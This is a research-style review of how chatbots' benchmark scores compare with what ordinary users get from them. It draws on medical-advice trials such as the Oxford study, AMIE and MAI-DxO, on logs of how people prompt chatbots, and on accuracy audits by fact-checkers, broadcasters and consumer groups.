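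Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was significant. The largest difference was 68.8% against 55.3%.

Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The interval is consistent with no benefit or a substantial one, but an increase as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found on written questions looks unlikely here.

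A benchmark question supplies the relevant facts in technical language and requires one decision. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to a model, judge whether the advice makes sense, and carry it out properly. Much of that skill is tacit, meaning people learn it more by watching and practising than by reading. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

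A practical task also fails if any one of its steps fails. A hypothetical procedure might have five steps that depend on knowledge, each with an 80% chance of success, and five that depend on manual skill, each with a 60% chance. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8⁵ × 0.6⁵, or about 2.5%. If a chatbot made every knowledge step certain and did nothing for the manual ones, the chance would roughly triple to 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and more than nine people in ten would still fail.

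A trial can miss a real effect. With the same invented numbers and about 77 people in each group, two people would succeed without the chatbot and six with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

People may also have done worse because they used the models poorly, even though everyone had four hours of training in using them. Four in ten of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often on the one task where the researchers could test this, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

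The laboratory trial has no model-alone score because a chatbot cannot do lab work by hand. The trial can therefore measure uplift, but not the gap between how the model performs alone and how people perform with it. A high benchmark score cannot replace either measurement. The MMLU study is a closer guide for people who want information or a decision, as most chatbot users do. They have no manual steps to carry out, but they do have to ask the right question and recognise the answer.

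## Trials of people seeking medical advice from a chatbot

In the Oxford trial, people who used a chatbot were worse at identifying what might be wrong with a patient than people who used a search engine or other familiar sources, and no better at choosing where to seek care. The chatbots could name a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole case, so most of the users' failures to name one arose in their exchange with the chatbot or in their choice of a final answer.

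### Ten cases and four groups

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024 and gave each one or two of ten written cases. One case described a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Each case included irrelevant details, so participants had to decide what mattered.

For each case, participants chose which of five kinds of care the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right kind of care, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Naming any one condition on that list counted as a right answer.

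The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it replies) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 answers.

Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full text of every case 60 times, with no person involved and no solved examples in the prompt. These runs give the API score, A. Participants used a chat window the researchers had connected to the same models through the API, so the trial doesn't measure the interface difference.

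### Where the right condition got lost

The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for the average number of relevant conditions in a final answer.

| Group | Model alone named a relevant condition | Chatbot mentioned one in the conversation | Person named one in the final answer | Relevant conditions per final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | below 34.5% | 0.42–0.54 |
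| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | below 34.5% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | below 34.5% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Usual sources | | | | 0.55–0.67 |

For GPT-4o, the rate of naming a relevant condition fell 29.0 points between the test of the model alone and the conversation, then more than 31.2 points between the conversation and the user's final answer, for a total drop of more than 60 points. Command R+ did worst alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. Even so, its users named the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers.

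The first loss belongs to the conversation difference (C − R). It may be an underestimate, because a condition counted even if the chatbot mentioned it early and left it out of its last reply. The second loss mostly belongs to the decision difference (R − U), but some of it comes from the scoring rule. If a chatbot suggests three conditions and one is on the doctors' list, the conversation counts as right. A user who copies all three is then certain to be right, but a user who writes down one at random has a one-in-three chance.

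The trial's averages suggest that people did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People wrote down 1.33 conditions, so picking at random would have given them about 0.45 correct ones, and they named about 0.51. Listing every suggestion would have raised their scores considerably, though a longer list of possible illnesses wouldn't necessarily help a patient decide what to do.

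Bean and colleagues point out that because people listed so few conditions, the rule worked much like requiring a single answer that matched the list. This is a fair defence of the participants' scores, but models tested alone could list many conditions. Part of the fall from 94.7% to below 34.5% therefore probably comes from comparing longer lists with shorter ones. Misspellings are unlikely to have affected the scores much, because the scoring software allowed for them. In a hand-checked sample of 200 answers, it wrongly rejected two and wrongly accepted two.

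The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If 34.5% of chatbot users had named one, about 48% of the control group would have done so, though the true figures must be a little lower. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions the doctors had flagged.

Bean and colleagues don't explain why the usual sources worked better for this. Perhaps it is because a page about a condition lists all its typical symptoms, so readers can check them against the case and notice any they had overlooked, whereas a chatbot's reply starts from what the person has typed.

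### Choosing where to seek care

The choice of care is a cleaner measure because everyone had to pick one of five options, so nobody could improve their score by listing more answers. The models also often chose wrongly on their own. GPT-4o chose the right kind of care in 64.7% of its attempts, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%, for an average of 56.3%. Even a person who told Llama 3 everything and followed its advice exactly would have been wrong about half the time.

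People using the chatbots chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time. GPT-4o's users scored more than 20 percentage points lower than the model alone. Llama 3's users scored roughly 5 points lower than that model alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The scores of the models alone may also depend on the answer format. In the dispute over ChatGPT Health, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that forcing a choice can change the care a model recommends.

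The control group did about as well as the chatbot users. Across all four groups, 43.0% of answers were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 6 points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit from the chatbots.

On their project website, Bean and colleagues conclude that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. In the trial, the control group named conditions better than the chatbot users did, but the groups did about the same at choosing care. Because most of the control group looked things up, the trial supports searching over chatbots for naming conditions but doesn't show that unaided judgment beats a chatbot.

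The participants did not seem to notice that the chatbot had not helped. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Missing symptoms and mixed advice

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the user never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

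Vague first messages caused the same problem in the scripted tests, but here the participants had the missing facts in a text in front of them. They presumably left out symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered. A doctor in a consultation would ask about symptoms the patient hadn't mentioned.

In the best-known example from the trial, two people described the headache case to GPT-4o in very similar words. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of bleeding around the brain. This may explain some of the difference, which Bean and colleagues present as inconsistency. The first reply was still wrong, because both people had reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. These can also be signs of meningitis, which was on the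 doctors' list for this case.

Some mistakes came from the chatbots. In two conversations, a chatbot began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, a chatbot focused on a single term that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling part of a US phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line.

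People also used the chatbots in ways that limited what they could learn. Several asked narrow yes-or-no questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" One person apparently held back some symptoms to check the chatbot's suggestions against them later. Another trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident". A few conversations started badly but improved. In one about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms until the user corrected it.

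Thirty conversations are enough to find these problems but not to estimate how common each is. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports that replies often mixed good and bad recommendations. This is consistent with the trial, where on average about two in three suggested conditions were wrong.

### Exam scores on the same conditions

Bean and colleagues compared these results with the kind of score developers publish. They selected 236 MedQA exam questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten cases. Each model answered them after seeing five solved examples.

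The model's exam score was higher than its users' accuracy in 56 of 60 comparisons, which covered three models, ten cases and the two questions that participants answered. In several comparisons, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding case right. Exam scores also barely predicted which cases people would find hard.

The second finding is weaker than it sounds. The researchers found only six exam questions about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage, the bleeding in the headache case, so a single question could move a model's score by 10 points or more. The models also did well on most topics, so their scores varied too little to predict much. An exam question that mentions a condition may not test how to recognise it from a patient's description. A larger set of closely matched questions might predict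 users' results somewhat better, but it would still have to account for what people leave out.

The five solved examples do not explain the gap between the exam and trial results. When the models answered the ten cases alone, they received no examples, and GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time.

### Old models and acted-out patients

All three models are from 2024. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit or the gap between benchmark scores and users' results would widen. Their data give some reason to doubt that users would benefit. Llama 3 alone named a relevant condition in 99.2% of attempts, which leaves almost no room for better medical knowledge to help, yet its users did no better than GPT-4o's. A stronger model could help more directly with the choice of care, because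 the models were often wrong about that on their own.

A newer model might also ask better questions, which could reduce the loss in the conversation. Whether it does depends on how the developer trains it as well as on what it knows.

The participants were not ill but acted out written cases. This may have made the task harder, because a person with real stomach pain knows where it hurts and can answer questions that no written case covers. It may also have made the task easier, because participants had a tidy description of their symptoms on the screen, which a frightened patient would lack. The researchers used written cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they suggest more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in this one. All the cases were common conditions, and people might gain more from a chatbot when they have an illness they have never heard of.

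Letting the control group search the web was the right comparison for measuring uplift, because anyone with a worrying symptom and a phone can look it up. But it ties the result to the trial's place and time. British participants had a free, well-organised public health website. Search engines rarely showed AI-written summaries in autumn 2024, whereas a control group today could hardly avoid them, so the two groups would differ less.

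### Chatbots that interview the patient

A chatbot can take over some of the work of deciding what is relevant. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested this on people with symptoms of their own. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app completed a conversation with a chatbot that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Software assigned each person at random to one of five versions:

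- one let the user lead, much as an ordinary chatbot does;
- two asked about the things medical students learn to ask about, such as where the problem is, when it began and what makes it worse;
- two kept asking questions of their own choosing before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

The researchers then checked whether a diagnosis the person had received from a health professional was among the chatbot's top five. Doctors judged this for 517 conversations. The two versions that asked standard medical questions included the diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and the two that chose their own questions included it 72.1% of the time. This difference was not significant, but all four versions did significantly better than the user-led version.

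The size of the improvement is less clear. Breda and colleagues describe accuracy as 27.57% higher on average. The user-led version was right about 59% of the time if that is a relative increase, or about 47% if it means percentage points. The reported significance levels fit a relative increase better, assuming roughly 100 conversations per version.

Two features of the study could have distorted the comparison. Before the doctors saw any conversations, the researchers used Gemini to remove those that contained too little information for a diagnosis. Patients' omissions did the most harm in those conversations, and the user-led version probably produced more of them, so the true benefit of an interview could be larger. On the other hand, only about a third of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled completed a conversation. If long interviews drove away people with vague or complicated complaints,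 the interviewing versions were left with easier cases, which would make the benefit look larger than it was.

Some participants had seen a doctor before they talked to the chatbot and may have described their symptoms with the diagnosis in mind. This would raise the measured accuracy of every version. Only people who later reported a diagnosis could count toward that accuracy, and they made up 9% of those who completed a conversation.

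In the Oxford trial, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants wrote one down afterwards in only 34.5% of cases. Breda and colleagues, who present their work as a response to that trial, misread the lower figure as what a chatbot's accuracy falls to when a layperson relays the facts. An interview can help the chatbot mention a relevant condition. The SymptomAI study did not measure what people took from the conversation, because nobody asked the participants what they had concluded or compared their decisions with those of people who had searched the web. Choosing from a list of five conditions might even be harder than choosing from two.

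Patients seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions, at least when they have agreed to take part in a study. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four small studies with a total of 163 people who had health questions of their own. Participants valued a chatbot that asked for context, even if this delayed its answer by several turns. In a blinded comparison, they rated such a chatbot more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. These are ratings of the conversation and may not show that the chatbot helped, since the GPT-4o users in the Oxford trial also thought well of a chatbot that had not helped them.

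### Patients at a Boston clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, gave AMIE, a Google chatbot that ran on Gemini 2.5, to 100 patients who had booked an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE interviewed each patient by text up to five days before the visit, provided a summary for the patient to correct, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

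Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnoses in the patients' records. AMIE's full list included the correct diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three suggestions included it in 75%. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, which covers the version published in *The Lancet*, reports a match in more than half of cases, apparently counting only the first suggestion. A patient who can remember only one suggestion would have the correct diagnosis at a rate closer to this last figure.

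The setting was much safer than a chat at home. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking mental health care, and patients had to use a computer instead of a phone. A doctor watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. The doctors never had to stop a conversation, but according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), they made corrections or additions in up to six cases.

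Brodeur and colleagues did not include a comparison group, and every patient went on to see a doctor. Their study is good evidence that real patients can give a chatbot enough information for a useful list of diagnoses if the chatbot interviews them properly, but it can't show what they would have done with the list on their own.

### When assistance helped

Some studies do report better decisions. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises work by Cotte and colleagues on an AI platform for assessing one's own symptoms. Patients were less uncertain after using it and made more appropriate use of health services, a result that concerns care they actually sought. A purpose-built platform may do better than a general chatbot because it can decide what to ask. But a change after using a tool is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned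 groups, since people may also become less uncertain as their symptoms develop.

Medical students gained far more from a language model than the Oxford participants did. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did.

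The students knew enough medicine to describe a case in the right terms and judge whether a suggestion fitted it. They also faced rarer diseases, where help can make more difference. But medical training alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

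### MAI-DxO and the patient who always answers

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, described in *Science* on 22 October 2026, runs several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. They ask questions, order tests and debate the diagnosis. A simulation based on a published case supplies the answers, so the system avoids almost all of the patient's part of the problem.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of complex cases and 80% of a separate set from emergency departments. The complex cases were 304 especially hard ones from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General doctors solved 22% of them without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web searches, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Doctors scored 47% on the emergency cases.

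As in the Oxford trial, the result depends partly on what the people in the comparison could use. The doctors scored 14 points higher when they could look things up. They also worked alone, although specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. The Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models and a further gain to the panel procedure. The best results came from using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

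In the terms used for the Oxford trial, MAI-DxO's 83% is closest to a best-prompt score, B. The task is more demanding than an exam question that supplies all the facts at once, because the system has to gather them. The result shows that an AI system can work out what it needs to know, which many of the Oxford participants could not do. But in a simulated case, the system gets an accurate answer to every question and the result of every test it orders, and no patient has to understand the conclusion or act on it.

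Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital whose clinic tested AMIE. Staff there can examine patients and run the tests the system requests. Someone using a chatbot at home can answer its questions but cannot run a blood test or a scan, so even a successful hospital study would leave home use largely untested.

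## Records of how people use chatbots and how good the answers are

Chat logs show what people type when no researcher has given them a question to answer. Most logged conversations are short, and few-shot prompts for factual questions seem to be rare. Audits by fact-checkers, broadcasters and consumer groups test chatbots on questions that are more ordinary than those in benchmarks. In three large audits from 2025 and 2026, testers faulted between 35% and 57% of the answers, though their definitions of a fault differed greatly.

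### Whose conversations the logs contain

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, by Chatterji and colleagues, sorted conversations by what the user wanted. According to *How2Everything* (2026), which reproduces some of the results, users asked for specific information in 18.3% of conversations, edits or criticism of a text in 10.6%, tutoring in 10.2% and how-to advice in 8.5%. Questions with a single checkable answer, which most of the experiments on prompts used, are therefore only part of what people ask a chatbot.

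Outside researchers can't read OpenAI's logs, so many use a public collection, *WildChat*, instead. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations, and collected a million of them. But these users were unusual. In a later, larger version of WildChat, only 8.7% of conversations asked for specific information, less than half the share in OpenAI's study.

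*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly sampled people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. WildChat users most resembled the heaviest Copilot users. Some of the WildChat traffic consisted of large numbers of prompts that followed identical templates, rather than conversations. WildChat therefore probably overstates how skilled the public is at prompting.

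What people ask also depends on the product. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of Copilot tasks at the start of the six-month study to 49.2% at the end. Both figures are far above OpenAI's 18.3%, presumably because Copilot was part of a search engine, although the two studies also defined their categories differently.

### Short chats and second attempts

Nearly 60% of WildChat conversations contain fewer than 1,000 tokens, including replies, according to *ThoughtTrace* (2026). In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, the share is over 90%. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words, enough for only one or two exchanges with replies of normal length.

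*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users' messages became shorter and simpler after the first one in a conversation, while *ThoughtTrace* found that their length stayed about the same. *ThoughtTrace* recorded longer and more detailed conversations, which may explain the difference.

People who continue a conversation often ask for another attempt. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted the messages in WildChat conversations with more than one turn.

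| Kind of message | Share of all user messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Positive feedback | 1.3% |

Excluding first requests, about 43% of the messages asked the chatbot to redo something. A benchmark that scores only the first reply misses any improvement that follows. But people ask for another attempt only if they notice a problem, and the logs rarely show whether the final answer was right. If a conversation ends after one reply, the answer may have been correct, or the user may have believed a wrong one.

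### How often people give examples

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) provides the best figure on how often users give examples. Anthropic had Claude check 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer website, for 11 habits that the company considers signs of skilled use. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports that around 41% of the conversations included examples of what good output looks like. Users clarified their goal in about half of the conversations, and in 85.7% they built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. They told Claude how they wanted it to work with them in only 30%.

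The 41% includes people who gave any example of good output, such as someone who pastes in an old cover letter and asks for a new one like it. A few-shot prompt for a factual question would contain other questions with their answers. Anthropic did not count these prompts separately, so the 41% is not the share of people who write few-shot prompts.

The sample also makes examples look more common than they are, because it included only conversations with several exchanges, and an example anywhere in the conversation counted. Anthropic acknowledges its users are probably skewed towards early adopters. Across all chatbot use, the share of conversations with any kind of example is probably well below 41%, and solved questions must be much rarer.

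In the 12.3% of conversations that produced code, a document or another such output, users were 13.4 percentage points more likely to provide an example and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format than in other conversations. Together with the overall figure, this implies that about 53% of these conversations contained an example, compared with 39% of the others. Users were also 3.7 points less likely to check facts in these conversations, though they may have tested the code or reread the document where Anthropic could not see it.

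The ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, calls few-shot prompting "a common technique when using chatbots". Anthropic's figures do not support this for factual questions. In the institute's own test on British public services, models given examples wrote shorter, less accurate answers. Other recent experiments also found that examples had small or negative effects.

Few users give the model an expert role, but such roles rarely improve accuracy anyway. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, report that users assigned the model a role in less than 10% of the WildChat sessions studied.

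### Blunter messages with the same information

Messages to chatbots have become less explicit. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. The later prompts were less polite and more fragmentary. The largest change was a 14.9-point shift from stating the requested action to leaving the model to infer it.

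Šekrst and Karlić suggest that people have learned how much a model can work out for itself. This seems plausible and, for many requests, harmless, but no model can infer which kind of speed "whats the fastest planet" refers to.

People do not seem to give a chatbot less information than they would give a person. In *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025), a language model rated customers' messages to chatbots and to human agents on six qualities. The messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but the two sets of messages did not differ significantly in how informative or clear they were.

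Equally informative messages to a human agent and a chatbot can lead to different results, because the human will often ask for missing facts while the chatbot may answer right away.

### Whether people improve with practice

In 2023, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed that people without AI expertise wrote prompts by trying things opportunistically instead of testing them systematically. The models of that time were more sensitive to wording than today's, so the study is better evidence of people's habits than of how much those habits hurt their results now.

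Zhu and colleagues followed 7,955 WildChat users through about 140,000 sessions and found that users settled into their ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions. Users began experimenting more again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Practice seems to help only a little. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users completed between 0 and 2% more of their tasks as they gained experience. The difference between light and heavy users was about ten times larger and existed from their first conversations, so heavy users had evidently arrived with different skills or tasks.

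"Completed" is a weak measure here, because GPT-4o-mini decided which tasks were completed and nobody checked whether the answers were true. Two human judges agreed on only 62% of a sample. GPT-4o-mini also tended to mark a conversation as incomplete when the user had no real task and had typed only "Hi".

Anthropic (2026) found a larger difference in its Economic Index report on learning curves. People who had joined Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and 4 when it also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use. Claude judged whether each conversation was successful.

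Anthropic says learning may explain the difference but notes that people who got poor results may have left before six months. The Copilot study partly avoids this problem by following the same people over time, and it found hardly any improvement. Much of the difference Anthropic found is therefore probably due to who joined early and who stayed.

None of these studies tested the effect of training, and neither did the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, because everyone in it was trained. A convincing test would randomly assign some people to a short course and then compare their answers with those of people who didn't take it, using the same questions.

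### The same 22 questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to the rules on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's team wrote the questions and reference answers, then graded the replies by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic matters.

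Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports mixed results. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics. But some gave outdated figures as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases, answers were clearly inconsistent. The report's introduction gives no overall error rate and does not specify whether the questions went through apps or APIs.

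An answer can change from one day to the next because the model picks its words partly by chance, a search returns different results, or the model has been updated. A user who asks only once can't tell that the answer would be different tomorrow. Repeating the questions daily is a good way to find such changes, but it doesn't broaden the test. Ten weeks of questions could produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot, all about the same 22 subjects.

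An earlier trial by Full Fact started a dispute about method. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutrally worded question about each claim they were checking, just before they published the fact check. Over five months they recorded 39 major errors, such as treating an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real. The published list contains 33 cases from before the fact checks appeared and six from afterwards, and several cases involve more than one model. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

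OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API instead of the typical consumer version of ChatGPT, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves. The second objection is stronger, since a model can't judge a picture it has not seen. But ordinary users paste links too, and a good reply to them would be that the model could not open the picture.

Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's articles on these claims were already online. Full Fact had already seen models correct themselves by citing those articles, so Google's test does not show what a user would have read on the day a false picture was spreading. As in the earlier dispute over voting information, nobody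 put the questions to the API and the website at the same time.

### Questions about the news

The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. It covers more countries than any other audit here. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions.

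The full report by the EBU and BBC found a significant issue in 45% of the answers. In 31% of answers, the issue concerned sources, such as a claim without proper attribution. For Gemini, that rate was 72%. At least 14% of all answers (45 minus 31) therefore had a significant problem of another kind. Fewer than 45% of answers would have misinformed a reader, because a true statement with a bad link counts as a fault.

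The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since the same report calls for giving publishers more control over how AI companies use their work. The grades could still be right, but journalists may well care more about attribution than most readers do.

In October 2025, the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a different audit, tested six commercial chatbots on news from six regional BBC services and found a performance gap for Hindi. Only one of the six services publishes in English, yet nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. Someone who asks about local news in another language may therefore get figures or quotations that differ from the local reporting.

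Auditors can raise the error rate by choosing harder questions. NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year before. NewsGuard builds its questions around provably false claims that are already in circulation. This is a sensible way to test resistance to propaganda, but it provides little evidence of how often chatbots get everyday questions wrong, such as those about train times.

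### Questions about money and travel

The consumer organisation Which? tested AI tools on the kind of question its British readers ask. One question in its *Can you trust AI* deliberately gave the annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. TechRound reports that ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Savers misremember limits too, but standard benchmark questions seldom contain such mistakes.

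The overall scores were 70% for the AI summaries in Google's search results, 69% for Gemini, 68% for Copilot, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI. Which? also reported errors about travel, including a Copilot answer that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed.

In a separate test of money questions, researchers at Which? gave each answer up to 20 points for accuracy and up to 80 for honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. Under such a system, a clear, relevant answer with a serious mistake could still score well, so a score of 70% doesn't necessarily mean that seven answers in ten were right.

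Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, graded answers much more strictly. It asked 121 money questions five times each and passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports the results for 17 current models, including free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

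| Questions or models | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| All questions, all models | 43% |
| Easiest questions | 54% |
| Hard questions | 12% |
| Free models | 37% |
| Paid models | 51% |

Under this rule, an answer that needs five items and has a 90% chance of including each one passes only 59% of the time. More than half of the failures were omissions. Multiplying the shares Randall gives by the failure rate suggests that about 32% of all answers failed because something was missing and about 3.5% because the model made up a rule. Invented rules were much less common, but an invented tax rule can do more damage than a missing deadline.

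Saturn's customers compete with free chatbots, so the company benefits from a high failure rate. The 14-point difference between free and paid models is harder to attribute to strict marking, since the same rule applied to both. This difference supports the view that a user's default model can matter more than how they ask. The best free model, GPT-5.6 Luna "(max)", failed 56% of the time. If "max" refers to the amount of reasoning, people who keep the default setting may get worse answers.

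### Why an error rate does not measure the gap

The best model in Saturn's test, Claude Opus 5, passed only 33% of the hard questions. That figure doesn't show whether a better prompt would have helped. If an expert added an instruction to state every limit, deadline and exception, and the score rose to 80%, people who ask plainly would be missing much of what the model can provide. If the score stayed at 33%, the prompt difference would be zero and the fault would lie with the model.

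Auditors typically write a complete question themselves, so their results are close to an API score or a chat-interface score and don't show how users' own wording and follow-up questions affect the answers.

The measured error rate also depends on which questions auditors choose. If a chatbot gets 5% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong, and four in five of the public's questions are easy, then 14% of the answers people receive are wrong. An audit with equal numbers of easy and hard questions would give an error rate of 27.5%. To estimate the error rate in everyday use, auditors would have to draw questions at random from real conversations and check each answer, which is expensive and raises privacy problems.

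### What people notice and what they learn

Users' impressions are a poor substitute for an audit. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that one in nine daily users say they have never encountered a hallucination, a false statement that the AI presents as fact. If only 1% of answers contained one, a person who asked one question a day would have about a 97% chance of receiving at least one within a year. Most long-term users who say they have never encountered a hallucination have probably received one without recognising it.

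Even so, people can learn from a source that makes mistakes. Researchers at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had people look into political issues with either a chatbot or an internet search. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. This held for all four issues, even when the researchers told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

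AISI's comparison comes closer to measuring uplift than any of the audits, because it tested what people believed afterwards. Chatbots offered no advantage over a search engine but did no harm either. This result may not carry over to a tax calculation, where one wrong figure can spoil an otherwise informative answer.
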